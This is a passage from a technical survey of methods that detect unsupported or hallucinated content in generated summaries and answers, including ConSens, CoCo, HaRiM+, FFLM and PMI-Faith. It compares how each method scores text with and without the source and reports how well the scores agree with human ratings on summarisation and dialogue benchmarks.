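The prefix contains everything the generator has already written, whether or not the source supports it. In the pottery example, the unsupported name "Moreno" had a shift of −0.29. If the answer mentions Moreno twice more, the scorer can copy the name from the answer in both passes, so the later mentions will have shifts close to zero. Repeated mentions of a supported name would have similar shifts.

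A claim that builds on an unsupported one can look well supported. Suppose the source states that the workshop's founder trained in Seville but doesn't name the founder. The answer states that Moreno founded the workshop and trained in Seville. Including the source might raise the probability of "Seville" from 0.01 to 0.60, a shift of 4.09 nats. But the source supports the claim that Moreno trained there only if Moreno was the founder, which it doesn't state.

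*Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) addresses this problem for ordinary confidence scores. The probability that a model gives a token takes the earlier tokens for granted, so the method tries to carry doubts about them forward. The reasoning follows the law of total probability. Suppose that a first claim has a probability of 0.2 of being true, and that a second claim has a probability of 0.9 of being true if the first is true and 0.1 if it is false. The second claim's overall probability is then

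0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

The language model provides only the 0.9, so the method trains an additional component that uses the model's attention to estimate how strongly each step depends on the one before. A two-pass detector could similarly carry low scores forward, but it would need a way to tell which later claims depend on the doubtful one. Otherwise, one invented name near the start would cast doubt on the whole answer.

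### Words that hardly move, and the ConSens score

Articles, conjunctions and other function words depend mostly on grammar, so a source seldom changes their probability much. It also hardly changes the probability of words that the answer repeats from the question. If a detector averages the change over every word, these words bring the score closer to zero, and a wordy answer scores lower than a terse one with the same facts.

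ConSens, the method by Vankov and colleagues, leaves such words out. From the answer "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist", it drops "David Baker" and "is" because the question contains them, and "a", "and" and the full stop because they belong to small, fixed classes of words and symbols. That leaves three words to score. Let P_E be their average perplexity without the source and P_C their average perplexity with it. Then

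r = log(P_E / P_C) and ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−r)) − 1.

This equals (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C). The score lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 if the source leaves the average perplexity unchanged.

Without a source, "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist" have perplexities of 4,814.38, 7,117.1 and 1.61, which average 3,977.70. With the sentence about protein design as the source, they have perplexities of 263.73, 293.92 and 1.72, which average 186.46. The ratio of the averages is 21.3, so r is 3.06 and the score is 0.91, as the paper reports.

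The table converts the perplexities into shifts for all three sources Vankov and colleagues tried. The last column replaces r with the mean of the three shifts.

| Source | "biochemist" | "computational" | "biologist" | Reported score | Recomputed score | Score from mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist who designs proteins | 2.90 | 3.19 | −0.07 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Nonsense about green ideas | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
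| English footballer | −3.88 | −2.16 | −0.01 | −0.94 | −0.92 | −0.77 |

The printed perplexities do not exactly reproduce the reported scores for the second and third sources, possibly because the formula averages over tokens while the paper's table lists whole words. The differences do not change the sign of either score.

"Biologist" is a real example of the prefix effect. After "computational", the scorer gives it a probability of about 0.62 without any source, so no source could raise its log-probability by more than 0.48 nats. A token threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag the word whatever the source. The sentence about the footballer makes "biochemist" and "computational" far less probable but lowers the log-probability of "biologist" by only 0.01. By that point the answer has already described Baker as a biochemist and begun to name a second profession, so the scorer can predict "biologist"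 from the answer's own words.

Neither profession appears in the sentence about protein design, so the large shifts in the model's predictions for "biochemist" and "computational" may reflect an inference or just the shared topic.

A shared topic does not always produce a strong signal. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shift to detect whether one document reuses the content of another. On pairs of news articles about the same event, a classifier based on the distribution of shifts reported reuse in only two of 1,600 pairs (0.125%). This result is reassuring for whole articles, but it is much weaker evidence about a single word like "biochemist", because a shared topic can make that word more likely without affecting most of the surrounding text.

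#### What averaging perplexities does

ConSens averages perplexities before taking the logarithm, so rare words can dominate the score. Without a source, the perplexities of the three words total about 11,933, of which "biologist" contributes only 1.61. If the sentence about protein design had made "biologist" a hundred times less probable, raising its perplexity from 1.61 to 161, the ConSens score would have fallen only from 0.91 to 0.89. A score based on the mean shift would have fallen from 0.76 to 0.24.

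This averaging sometimes helps. In the pottery example, "1987" has a perplexity of 50 without the source and 1.25 with it, while "Moreno" goes from 25 to 33. The invented name dominates the average with the source and lowers the score to 0.37, compared with 0.69 for the mean shift. ConSens is therefore sensitive to an unsupported word that remains improbable, such as an invented name, but not to one that sounds ordinary in context.

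The averaging also makes the word filter less important than it appears. Suppose that each of the six excluded words and punctuation marks in the Baker example had a perplexity of 2 in both passes. Putting them back would leave the ConSens score at 0.91, because they add only 12 to each total. If the score used the mean shift instead, they would lower it from 0.76 to 0.32. Vankov and colleagues justify the filter by saying that such words probably have similar perplexities with and without the source, but they do not test the score without the filter.

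#### What a word filter gives up

A filter can also discard the words that make an answer wrong. If the source says that some of the kilns survived a fire and the answer says that all of them did, the only wrong word is a determiner, which ConSens discards. The filter also drops words that appear in the question. If someone asks whether the workshop opened in 1978 or 1987, it drops the year from the answer, even though only the year determines whether the answer is correct.

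Weights are a less drastic option. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes one such method, TokenSAR, which was designed for ordinary confidence scores. It leaves out each token in turn, compares the meaning of the remaining text with the original, and gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning. The weighted score is

Σ over t of [ −log p(token t) × R(t) / ΣR ],

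where R(t) is the relevance of token t and ΣR is the sum of all the relevances.

The same weights could apply to shifts. Suppose "Moreno", with a shift of −0.29 and a relevance of 1, appears with four function words, each with a shift of 0 and a relevance of 0.1. The weighted mean is −0.21, compared with −0.06 for the plain mean. This weighting requires a comparison of meanings for every token. A token in the middle of a long name may also receive too little weight, because the rest of the name still identifies the person.

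### Scoring by sentence

Averaging over a smaller unit reduces dilution. Bouke averages the shifts within each sentence, which requires no extra passes. If the five invented tokens from the earlier example fall in a 20-token sentence whose other 15 tokens have a mean shift of 1.0, the sentence's mean is 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the whole answer.

Means over fewer tokens are noisier, so it is not obvious that this helps. Let a unit of n tokens contain k unsupported ones, and let Δ be the difference in mean shift between supported and unsupported tokens. The error lowers the unit's mean by kΔ/n. If individual shifts vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the mean is σ/√n. Relative to the noise, the error therefore has a size of

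(kΔ/n) / (σ/√n) = kΔ / (σ√n).

With k = 5, Δ = 1 and σ = 2, the formula gives 0.25 for a 100-token answer, 0.56 for a 20-token sentence and 1.12 for the five-token name alone. A smaller unit is better as long as it still contains the whole error. The formula is only a rough guide, because real shifts are not independent and a few are much larger than the rest. On all three of Bouke's benchmarks, sentence scores ranked unsupported sentences better than answer scores did, which agrees with the direction of the formula.

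Sentence scores do not identify the wrong word, however, and half of the spans in RAGTruth are no more than five words long. Scoring by sentence also does not remove the prefix effects, because the scorer still processes each sentence with all the earlier ones before it. A program could delete the earlier sentences from both inputs, but it would need two passes for every sentence and would lose the context that shows whom "she" refers to in a sentence such as "She trained in Seville."

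### Taking the lowest-scoring part

Sometimes a user needs one decision about a whole answer, such as whether to send it to a customer. An answer with nine good sentences and one invented one should not pass just because its average score is high. Bouke therefore also scores an answer by its lowest-scoring sentence. With his largest scorer, this method found flawed answers better than the mean did on two of his three benchmarks.

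Long answers are more likely to trigger false alarms because each sentence could be wrongly flagged. If each supported sentence independently has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, a fully supported answer of ten sentences has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and one of twenty sentences has a 64% chance. Lowering the threshold for long answers would reduce the false alarms but miss more real errors.

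The rule works badly on single tokens. Even in a fully supported answer, the lowest-scoring token is likely to be a function word or the end of a name, with a shift near or below zero. In the Baker example with the relevant source, that token would be "biologist". The lowest-scoring part therefore has to be large enough to include at least one token that the source could have made much more probable.

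A quantile is less extreme than a minimum. For instance, a tenth of the scores fall below the 0.1 quantile. Gupta and colleagues found that quantiles of token probabilities often worked better than sums or averages in their systems of small and large models. But no single quantile was best on every dataset, so they trained a rule that combines several. A detector that needs such training loses part of its advantage over a trained verifier, because it also requires labelled examples.

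Guo and colleagues do the reverse and average only the highest token shifts. They want to know whether a document draws on a source at all, and a few strongly affected passages can show this even if most of the text is original. For detecting unsupported text, the same rule would ignore the tokens with low shifts, which are the ones that matter, so the 100-token answer with the invented name would score as well as a faultless one.

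### Smoothing over neighbours

Unsupported words tend to occur together. In RAGTruth, according to Itkin, the word after an unsupported word is also unsupported 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported word. A detector can use this by smoothing scores across neighbouring tokens. If the first token of an invented name looks suspicious, smoothing makes the later tokens look suspicious too, when they would otherwise look normal. Smoothing can also spread the large shift of a supported name's first token to the rest of the name, so that the detector doesn't wrongly flag it.

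The simplest form of smoothing is a moving average, which can hide a short error. *InfoGain-RAG* averages token probabilities over a sliding window so that one improbable token does not ruin the score of a long answer. With a window of three, a token with a probability of 0.001 between two tokens at 0.97 receives a smoothed value of 0.65. This is reasonable when the answer is known to be correct and the documents are being tested, as in *InfoGain-RAG*, but a detector of unsupported text needs to find those isolated improbable tokens.

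Furumai and colleagues use a more careful method. Their classifier first gives each token a score s between 0 and 1, where a high value means that the token is probably unsupported. The smoothing step then assumes that neighbouring tokens share a label with probability p, and computes a new score for each token from the whole sequence. For a token between two neighbours that are almost certainly supported, the new score is approximately

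s(1 − p)² / [ s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p² ].

They set p to 0.993 for finding unsupported tokens. Smoothing then lowers an isolated token's score from 0.99 to about 0.005. To decide whether an answer contains any unsupported text, they take its highest token score and use a lower p of 0.93, which would leave the same token at about 0.36. In one of their examples, smoothing joined scattered high scores into a span closer to the human annotation, but it also merged separate errors and covered the supported words between them. Smoothing is most likely to remove single-word spans, which make up about a tenth of the spans in RAGTruth and can be errors such as a wrong year or name.

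## Agreement with human judgments of whole summaries and replies

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups used versions of the two-pass comparison to score whole summaries or chatbot replies, and most checked the scores against human ratings. They usually report a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line, while Spearman and Kendall correlations compare only how they rank the texts. All three equal 1 for perfect agreement and are close to 0 when scores and ratings are unrelated.

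The summaries come mainly from two collections of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM) and XSum. CNN/DM summaries have several sentences and reuse much of the article's wording, while an XSum summary is a single sentence that usually rephrases the article. Most of the scores in this section agree less well with human ratings on XSum than on CNN/DM.

### Labelling noisy training data

*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) used the comparison to label training data. The dataset, WikiBio, pairs tables of facts about people with sentences describing them. About 62% of the sentences contain information missing from the table, so a model trained on them also learns to invent details.

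She trained two models with the same architecture on the same sentences, but gave only one of them the table. The score of a sentence is the share of its tokens for which the model with the table predicted a different token and the model without the table gave the actual token a higher probability. Suppose a table lists the profession "writer" but no nationality, and the sentence calls the person a French writer. The model with the table predicts that the profession comes next, so it gives "French" a lower probability than the other model does.

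A token counts if its shift is negative and the scorer's top choice was another token. The size of the shift doesn't matter, so "Moreno" in the pottery example, with a shift of −0.29, would count as much as a word with a shift of −3.88.

Filippova divided the sentences into five equal groups by score and trained a new model with a tag for the group in its input. She had this model generate sentences with the cleanest tag. People rated 200 outputs from each model, counting inferences from everyday knowledge as faithful. They judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful, compared with 66% of the tagged model's. Both models' sentences covered 4.5 table cells on average. Tags based on a count of words missing from the table raised faithfulness to 76% but lowered coverage to 4.3 cells. Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data, as measured by word overlap, made the outputs less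 complete.

These ratings show that the labels help in training, but not how accurately the score finds unsupported text, because Filippova did not compare the score with human labels for individual sentences. Such a comparison would be useful for cases like her example of a sentence that calls Ozren Nedoklan a Yugoslav footballer and manager. His table has no field for occupation and never mentions Yugoslavia, yet the sentence scores zero, meaning no sign of unsupported text. Filippova explains that the names of his clubs and his years as a manager imply both occupations. A person would still have to decide whether the club names also support "Yugoslav".

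### Subtracting what the scorer expects anyway

*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoCo, a score for finished summaries based on a causal argument. The argument is that a summary depends on both the source and the language prior, meaning what the model has learned about how texts usually continue. For example, a model trained on many mentions of green leaves may write "green leaves" even when the source describes red maple leaves.

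The argument isolates the effect of the source in three steps:

1. The total effect of source and prior is the outcome with both minus the outcome with neither.
2. The effect of the prior is the outcome with only the prior minus the outcome with neither.
3. Subtracting the second effect from the first leaves the outcome with both minus the outcome with only the prior.

Nobody can observe the outcome with neither the source document nor the model's prior, because a trained model always has its prior, but that term cancels out. The two remaining terms are the model's scores for the summary with and without the source. This derivation covers only how much the summary depends on its source. Xie and colleagues also assume that a summary that relies more on its source is more likely to agree with it.

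Their scorer was BART, which they had trained to summarise articles. Because it had always received an article in training, they warn that such a model may give almost every token a probability near zero when the input is empty. The difference between the passes would then be nearly the same as the probability with the source. They therefore hid only the parts of the source that relate to the summary. They tried masking single tokens, spans of five tokens, whole sentences and the whole document.

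They also scored only key tokens, such as nouns and verbs, to keep function words from dominating the average. The formula uses plain probabilities without logarithms:

CoCo = mean over key tokens of [ p(token | source, prefix) − p(token | masked source, prefix) ].

In one example, an article reports that Tiger Woods practised at Augusta on Monday, and the summary calls him "the American". The score is 0.63 for "Monday", 0.41 for "Augusta" and 0.03 for "American". Woods is American, but the article does not mention his nationality, so the low score correctly marks the word as unsupported.

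With sentence masking, CoCo had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of 235 CNN/DM summaries. The best competing method, which generates questions and compares the answers, reached 0.49. On 1,200 summaries from another CNN/DM collection, SummEval, CoCo reached 0.42 and the best competitor 0.38. On 239 XSum summaries, CoCo reached only 0.24 and the best competitor 0.20. At 0.24, CoCo's scores account for about 6% of the variation in the ratings. Masking the whole document gave 0.55, 0.41 and 0.20 on the three sets, so the choice of what to mask had a modest effect.

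Xie and colleagues recommend scoring summaries with a model that did not write them, since a model may give its own output higher scores. However, in their XSum test, a BART model wrote the summaries and the scorer was also a BART model, trained on XSum.

### Does the second pass improve agreement?

The comparison in the CoCo paper leaves out the simplest alternative, the mean log-probability of the summary with the source in the input. This one-pass score is called BARTScore when the scorer is BART. *CoP* (She, Geng and colleagues, 2022) includes it, and Jia and colleagues later reran the same methods. The table gives the Pearson correlations from both papers for the summaries on which Xie and colleagues tested CoCo.

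| Method | CNN/DM, She and colleagues | CNN/DM, Jia and colleagues | XSum, She and colleagues | XSum, Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass with the source (BARTScore) | 0.714 | 0.673 | 0.227 | 0.080 |
| CoCo with sentence masking | 0.588 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.165 |
| CoP | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.266 | 0.266 |

CoCo does clearly worse than a single pass on CNN/DM in the first paper, but better on both datasets in the second. She and colleagues give the same figures for CoCo as the original paper, so they probably compared a published result with their own run of BARTScore. The same method's correlation differs by up to 0.15 between the two papers, which is more than most of the differences between methods, so it is uncertain how much CoCo's second pass adds.

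In its second pass, CoP leaves the source intact and adds a copy of the summary to the input, which should raise the probability of an unsupported word more than that of a supported one. She et al. object to masking the source because masked text is not fluent, so the score reflects the damage as well as the missing information. Jia et al. later adopted CoP's comparison as the part of their score that avoids the upper limit on the shift.

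She and colleagues illustrate the difference with two summaries. One says that a man is missing "in the republic of Ireland in the republic of Ireland", which is clumsy but consistent with its source. The other is fluent but wrongly reports that Uganda drew a football match against Uganda. CoP scores the first summary higher, while CoCo scores the second higher. However, they report CoCo values of −4.45 and −2.87, and the published formula cannot give a value below −1. They must have calculated or scaled CoCo differently, so the example is weak evidence against CoCo.

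Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, combine the two passes in another way. For each token, let p be its probability with the source and q its probability without it. Then

HaRiM = mean of (1 − p) × [1 − (p − q)]

HaRiM+ = mean of log p − 7 × HaRiM.

HaRiM is meant to measure the risk of unsupported text. In the pottery example, it is 0.04 for "1987" and 0.98 for "Moreno". It is also low for "Paris" with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95, despite the tiny shift, so the formula largely avoids the problem caused by the upper limit on the shift. However, the probability without the source, q, has little influence on the risk for improbable words. If q for "Moreno" were 0 instead of 0.04, the risk would fall only from 0.98 to 0.94.

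This may also explain why Son and colleagues could replace a separate language model with BART running on an empty source and get nearly the same HaRiM values (a correlation of 0.997), which seems to conflict with the warning about empty inputs. If q has little effect on those values, then an unreliable q would barely change them.

The improvement over a single pass was small on most of the data. On the CNN/DM part of the FRANK collection, the Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.424 for HaRiM+ and 0.413 for BARTScore. On FRANK's XSum summaries the two were nearly equal, at 0.136 and 0.137. The gain was larger for the consistency ratings in SummEval, where the correlation rose from 0.197 to 0.251.

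Son and colleagues also found that HaRiM+ gives higher scores to summaries written by the scoring model itself. In one example, this bias outweighed a factual error. For an article about Manchester City losing to Crystal Palace, a journalist's summary scored 1.72. Changing it to say that an expensive player was *not* left on the bench, which contradicts the article, lowered the score only to 1.53. The scoring model's own summary scored 3.70, even though it says that Yaya Toure was left on the bench and the article describes how he brought his team back into the game.

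### Three comparisons in one score

Jia and colleagues replaced the specialised summariser with LLaMA, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and called their score FFLM. The score combines three changes in log-probability: the summary's when the source is added, the source's when the summary is added, and the summary's when a copy of the summary is added to the source. Each token's change is weighted as described earlier. To compare the score with human ratings, they weighted the three changes 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. For yes-or-no decisions, they chose the weights using separate validation data.

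They tested these decisions on SummaC, a benchmark of six datasets. SummaC scores methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported summaries a method accepts and the share of unsupported ones it flags. Random guessing scores 50%. The table shows results for the first and third parts alone, the full score, and the verdicts of the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

| Dataset | Source added | Copy of summary added | Full FFLM | ChatGPT |
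|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 52% | 64% | 72% | 63% |
| SummEval | 65% | 83% | 84% | 77% |
| FRANK | 76% | 83% | 84% | 81% |
| Polytope | 55% | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| FactCC | 56% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| XSumFaith | 61% | 54% | 59% | 65% |

The full score beat ChatGPT on five of the six datasets while using a far smaller model, but most of its performance comes from the copy. The plain comparison with and without the source was little better than guessing on three datasets. Its Pearson correlation with the ratings of the 235 CNN/DM summaries was only 0.12, compared with 0.74 for the copy.

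The limit on the shift probably explains part of this gap. Two faithful summaries can have very different mean shifts if the words of one are easier to predict without the article. Comparing mean shifts across articles therefore partly measures how predictable their subjects are. The comparison with the copy avoids this problem because it does not use the probability without the source.

The parts also respond to different errors. Jia and colleagues found that the two comparisons that add the source or the summary were relatively good at detecting content not in the article. The comparison that uses the copy was relatively good at detecting wrong names, relations and links between sentences. This makes sense because the source does little to raise the probability of an invented detail, but it can still raise the probability of a sentence that confuses two people from the article, because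 of the sentence's wording.

XSum remained difficult. On XSumFaith, FFLM reached 59%, compared with 65% for ChatGPT and 66% for a trained verifier. On FRANK's XSum summaries, FFLM had a Pearson correlation of 0.27 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for ChatGPT. Using the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA as the scorer did not consistently improve on the 7-billion version.

The kind of scorer mattered more for ranking summarisation systems by faithfulness. Both CoP and HaRiM ranked the 16 systems in SummEval much less accurately with BART than with LLaMA. Jia and colleagues attribute this to BART giving higher scores to summaries that rephrase the article, although the systems that copy sentences from it are generally more faithful.

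A small model's probabilities also matched human ratings better than the ratings it gave when asked. Vicuna, a version of the same LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, gave ratings that had a Pearson correlation of only 0.18 with the human ratings of FRANK's CNN/DM summaries. FFLM scores computed from Vicuna's probabilities had a correlation of 0.63.

### Chatbot replies

The plain comparison did much better on dialogue. PMI-Faith, the score by Nandwani and colleagues, is the conditional PMI of a reply, without masks, word filters or weights. They computed it with BLOOM-560m, which has 560 million parameters, and F1 varied by only 0.02 across eight scoring models with up to 7 billion parameters.

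On the 11,059 BEGIN replies, they compared it with Q², a method that generates questions from a reply, answers them from the document and checks whether the answers match. They chose the thresholds using separate data.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI-Faith | 0.607 | 0.818 | 0.697 | 0.907 |
| PMI-Faith without the dialogue | 0.592 | 0.704 | 0.643 | 0.861 |
| Q² | 0.517 | 0.744 | 0.610 | 0.795 |

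The dialogue accounts for 0.054 of the 0.087 lead in F1. Q² does not use the dialogue, which can lead to mistakes. In one example, a user asks for the genre of the film *Home Alone*, and the chatbot correctly replies that "it is a comedy". Q² generates the question "What is it called?" from the reply and finds that "a comedy" does not match "Home Alone", so it rejects the reply.

The F1 scores in the table are for recognising fully supported replies, which make up 23.3% of the test. A precision of 0.607 means about four in ten of the accepted replies contain something unsupported. When scored on flagging unsupported replies instead, the same decisions give an F1 of about 0.89, only slightly above the 0.87 from flagging every reply. The AUC of 0.907 is more informative than these F1 scores.

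PMI-Faith did worse with longer sources. Its F1 was 0.771 on Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.663 on CMU-DoG and 0.584 on TopicalChat. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced BEGIN, reports that sources in these sets average 27, 215 and 271 words, and it found the same pattern in the older metrics it tested. The sets also differ in topic and style, so length may not be the only cause. A trained classifier called FaithCritic did slightly better than PMI-Faith on Wizard of Wikipedia, with an F1 of 0.794, but its training data came from that set, and its F1 on TopicalChat was only 0.039.

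#### Generic replies

BEGIN has a third category for replies such as "I don't know about that" or "Hello there!", which add no new information. Nandwani and colleagues counted these generic replies as negatives, along with unsupported ones. This favours their method, because a greeting is about as probable with the document as without it and so has a low PMI.

The advantage is small. Generic replies make up 6.4% of BEGIN, or about 8% of the negatives. Even if PMI-Faith ranked them all below every supported reply, its AUC on the remaining negatives would still be about 0.90. Its F1 would be the same without them, because correct rejections do not affect precision or recall for supported replies. Competing methods probably had a similar advantage, since Dziri and colleagues found that metrics based on word overlap and similarity of meaning typically scored generic replies even lower than unsupported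 ones.

PMI's low scores for generic replies matter more if a chatbot should be free to greet people or admit that it does not know. If generic replies counted as acceptable and PMI-Faith rejected all of them, its recall would fall from 0.82 to about 0.64 and its F1 from 0.70 to about 0.62. Nandwani and colleagues note that these low scores also cause problems when PMI guides the writing of replies.

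The unsupported category is a mixture of contradictions, additions and off-topic replies. Dziri and colleagues tried to separate these in a pilot study but found the boundaries too hard to define. The AUC therefore does not show how well PMI-Faith detects contradictions. One of their examples is likely to be difficult for PMI-Faith. The source says that Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and the reply says that Starr created Pokémon and Carlin directed it. Both names are in the source, which probably raises their likelihood in the reply.

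### Copied wording and the value of a correlation

A score can agree with human ratings without measuring support. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared two trained verifiers, FactCC and DAE, with a simple measure of copying, the average length of the passages in a summary that are copied word for word from the article. On CNN/DM summaries, this measure agreed with human ratings about as well as DAE and better than FactCC. Both verifiers' scores also correlated more strongly with copying than with the ratings. For DAE, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.38.

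How much a system copies is a useful clue to its faithfulness as long as some systems copy much more than others. Durmus and colleagues measured how often each metric agreed with people about which of two summarisation systems was more faithful. Over all pairs of 16 systems, copying agreed with people 81% of the time and DAE 80%. Among systems that were faithful but copied little, which were the ones developers most wanted to compare, the figures fell to 40% and 38%, below the 50% expected by chance.

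They did not test a two-pass score, but there is reason to expect a similar problem, because copied words are often much more probable with the source than without it. Son and colleagues report that HaRiM+ correlates above 0.6 with the number of word sequences in the summary that are not in the article. The share of new four-word sequences alone had a Kendall correlation of 0.392 with the ratings of the 235 CNN/DM summaries, compared with 0.478 for HaRiM+. The drop on XSum, where summaries copy little, also fits this explanation.

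Later work found similar weaknesses in other metrics. According to *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), metrics do best on summaries that a classifier can judge from surface features such as word overlap, and even the stronger metrics do poorly on the rest. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrote summaries in seven ways that kept the facts the same, and the scores from some of the six metrics tested changed substantially.

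A correlation with ratings shows that a score helps predict which texts people will judge faithful. That can be enough to choose the best of several drafts or to send the most doubtful ones to a reviewer. But the correlation does not show which word is wrong or whether the score would change if the source no longer supported the answer. Testing the latter requires changing the source while keeping the answer fixed.

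Larger models that judge a text directly now generally predict human ratings better than these scores do. *UniSumEval* (2024) found that such judges generally agreed with people more than methods based on questions or entailment, with correlations of up to 0.68 for faithfulness and completeness. On the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives an agreement with experts on consistency, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.65 for Gemma-3 and 0.55 for Qwen-3.5. FFLM had a Pearson correlation of 0.56 and a Spearman correlation of 0.47 on the same set. Alpha is stricter than these correlations because it is also lower when a judge's ratings are consistently too high or too low.

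*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that LLM judges tend to assume a text is faithful, and that their scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a study of short hotel descriptions, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that some judges marked too many errors and others too few.

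## Experiments that remove, replace or corrupt the source

A score that responds to evidence should fall when the source no longer contains that evidence. How far it falls depends on the scorer's input in the second pass, where the source may be removed, replaced or corrupted.

### Choosing the second input

| Second input | What the shift measures | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| No source | Everything the source contributes, including its topic and vocabulary | Input length, token positions and format |
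| An unrelated document | The source's advantage over irrelevant text | The new document affects predictions in its own way |
| The source without its key sentences | What those sentences add to the rest | Length and positions, but only slightly |
| The source without one passage | What that passage adds to the others | Length and positions |
| The source with one fact changed | The scorer's preference for the original fact | Little, but the false fact now competes with the original |

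An invented example shows how much the shift depends on which version of the source is used for comparison. Suppose the scorer gives "1987" a probability of 0.02 with no source, 0.05 with the pottery source minus the sentence that states the year, and 0.80 with the full source. Of the total shift of 3.69 nats, 2.77 come from the key sentence and 0.92 from the rest of the source. An unsupported word such as "glazes" might rise from 0.001 with no source to 0.010 with the shortened source and stay there with the full one. Its shift is 2.30 nats compared with no source but zero compared with the shortened source.

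Deleting the key sentences therefore isolates the evidence best. This is mainly useful in experiments, because it requires knowing which sentence supports each claim, and finding that sentence is most of a detector's task. CoCo used a similar method, masking the parts of an article that relate to the summary.

An unrelated document keeps the input's length and layout, but it can distort the scorer's predictions. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, giving it three true passages on other subjects and an instruction to answer only from the supplied passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs. A scorer with the same instruction would probably assign a high probability to a refusal, so any real answer would get a low probability in the second pass and therefore a large shift, whether or not the source supports it.

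### The ConSens experiments

Vankov and colleagues tested ConSens, their perplexity-based score, in three experiments. Llama 3.2 1B was the scorer, and the second input had no source.

One experiment used WikiEval, a dataset in which each question comes with a Wikipedia excerpt and two ChatGPT answers, one written with the excerpt and one from memory. The mean score was 0.83 for answers written with the excerpt and −0.34 for those from memory, and the AUC was 0.92.

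This experiment tests whether an answer was written with the source available, not whether the source supports it. If ChatGPT gave a correct date without the excerpt and the excerpt confirms it, the answer is supported, but a high score for it counts as a mistake. An answer written with the excerpt may contain an invented detail, and a high score for that answer counts as a success.

The experiment on biomedical abstracts comes closer to testing support. GPT-4o wrote 657 questions, each about two consecutive sentences of an abstract, and answered them from the whole abstract. Vankov and colleagues then scored each answer against the full abstract and against the abstract without those two sentences. The shortened abstract kept the topic and most of the terminology, but the mean score fell from 0.95 to 0.27, with an AUC of 0.93. A score of 0.95 means the answer's average perplexity is 39 times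 as high without the source as with it, while 0.27 means it is only 1.7 times as high.

Some answers still scored close to 1 after the deletion. Abstracts often repeat a finding in their conclusion, so the shortened text may still have supported some of these answers. Vankov and colleagues do not report checking this.

In the last experiment, a program retrieved the three most similar abstracts for each question, and GPT-4o answered from all three. The experiment used only the 88% of questions for which the three included the right abstract. ConSens scored each answer three times, leaving out a different abstract each time. Leaving out the right abstract gave the lowest score in 89% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance. The AUC was 0.88.

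The table gives the AUC for four sizes of Llama scorer and two other methods. One is the judge, a commercial tool that uses GPT-4 Turbo to list an answer's main points and check what share of them the source supports. The other is text similarity, which compares numerical representations of the answer and the source.

| Experiment | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B | GPT-4 Turbo judge | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
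| Answer written with or without the excerpt | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Two key sentences removed | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| One of three abstracts removed | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

ConSens clearly outperformed the judge only when the key sentences were missing. Part of that lead may come from the labels, which mark the judge wrong when it correctly accepts an answer because the conclusion repeats the finding.

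Larger scorers did not help, and in the retrieval experiment the AUC fell steadily as the scorer grew. A larger model may already predict more of the biomedical facts without the source, which would reduce how far the source could shift its predictions, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

### Changing a fact to see where an answer came from

A model that has the source may still answer from memory. To test for this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave six open models questions, each with five retrieved passages, and looked for a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model had relied on the passages if it now gave the false value, and on memory if it repeated the original.

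Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory, depending on the model. For the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, the share rose from 8.5% when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years to 17.6% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. About a quarter of this model's answers included both values and an objection that the source seemed wrong.

Abbas and colleagues then tested which scores could distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the passages. A score that compares the model's predictions with and without the passages at the disputed value had a mean AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for ConSens, which averages over the words of the sentence. This difference would be expected if the other words dilute the signal.

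However, most of the signal came from the model's predictions without the passages. The comparison mainly detected whether the model had already learned the value, which is only a clue to whether it used its memory. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to act on.

An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, did no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That does not fit the experiment, because after the replacement no passage contained the remembered value. The entailment model should have rejected those answers, but it apparently failed to detect the changed values. The result is evidence against that entailment model, but weaker evidence against support checks in general.

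### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out attribution looks for the passage that an answer depends on most. It scores the answer with the whole source, then again with each passage left out:

drop for passage i = log p(answer | source, question) − log p(answer | source without passage i, question).

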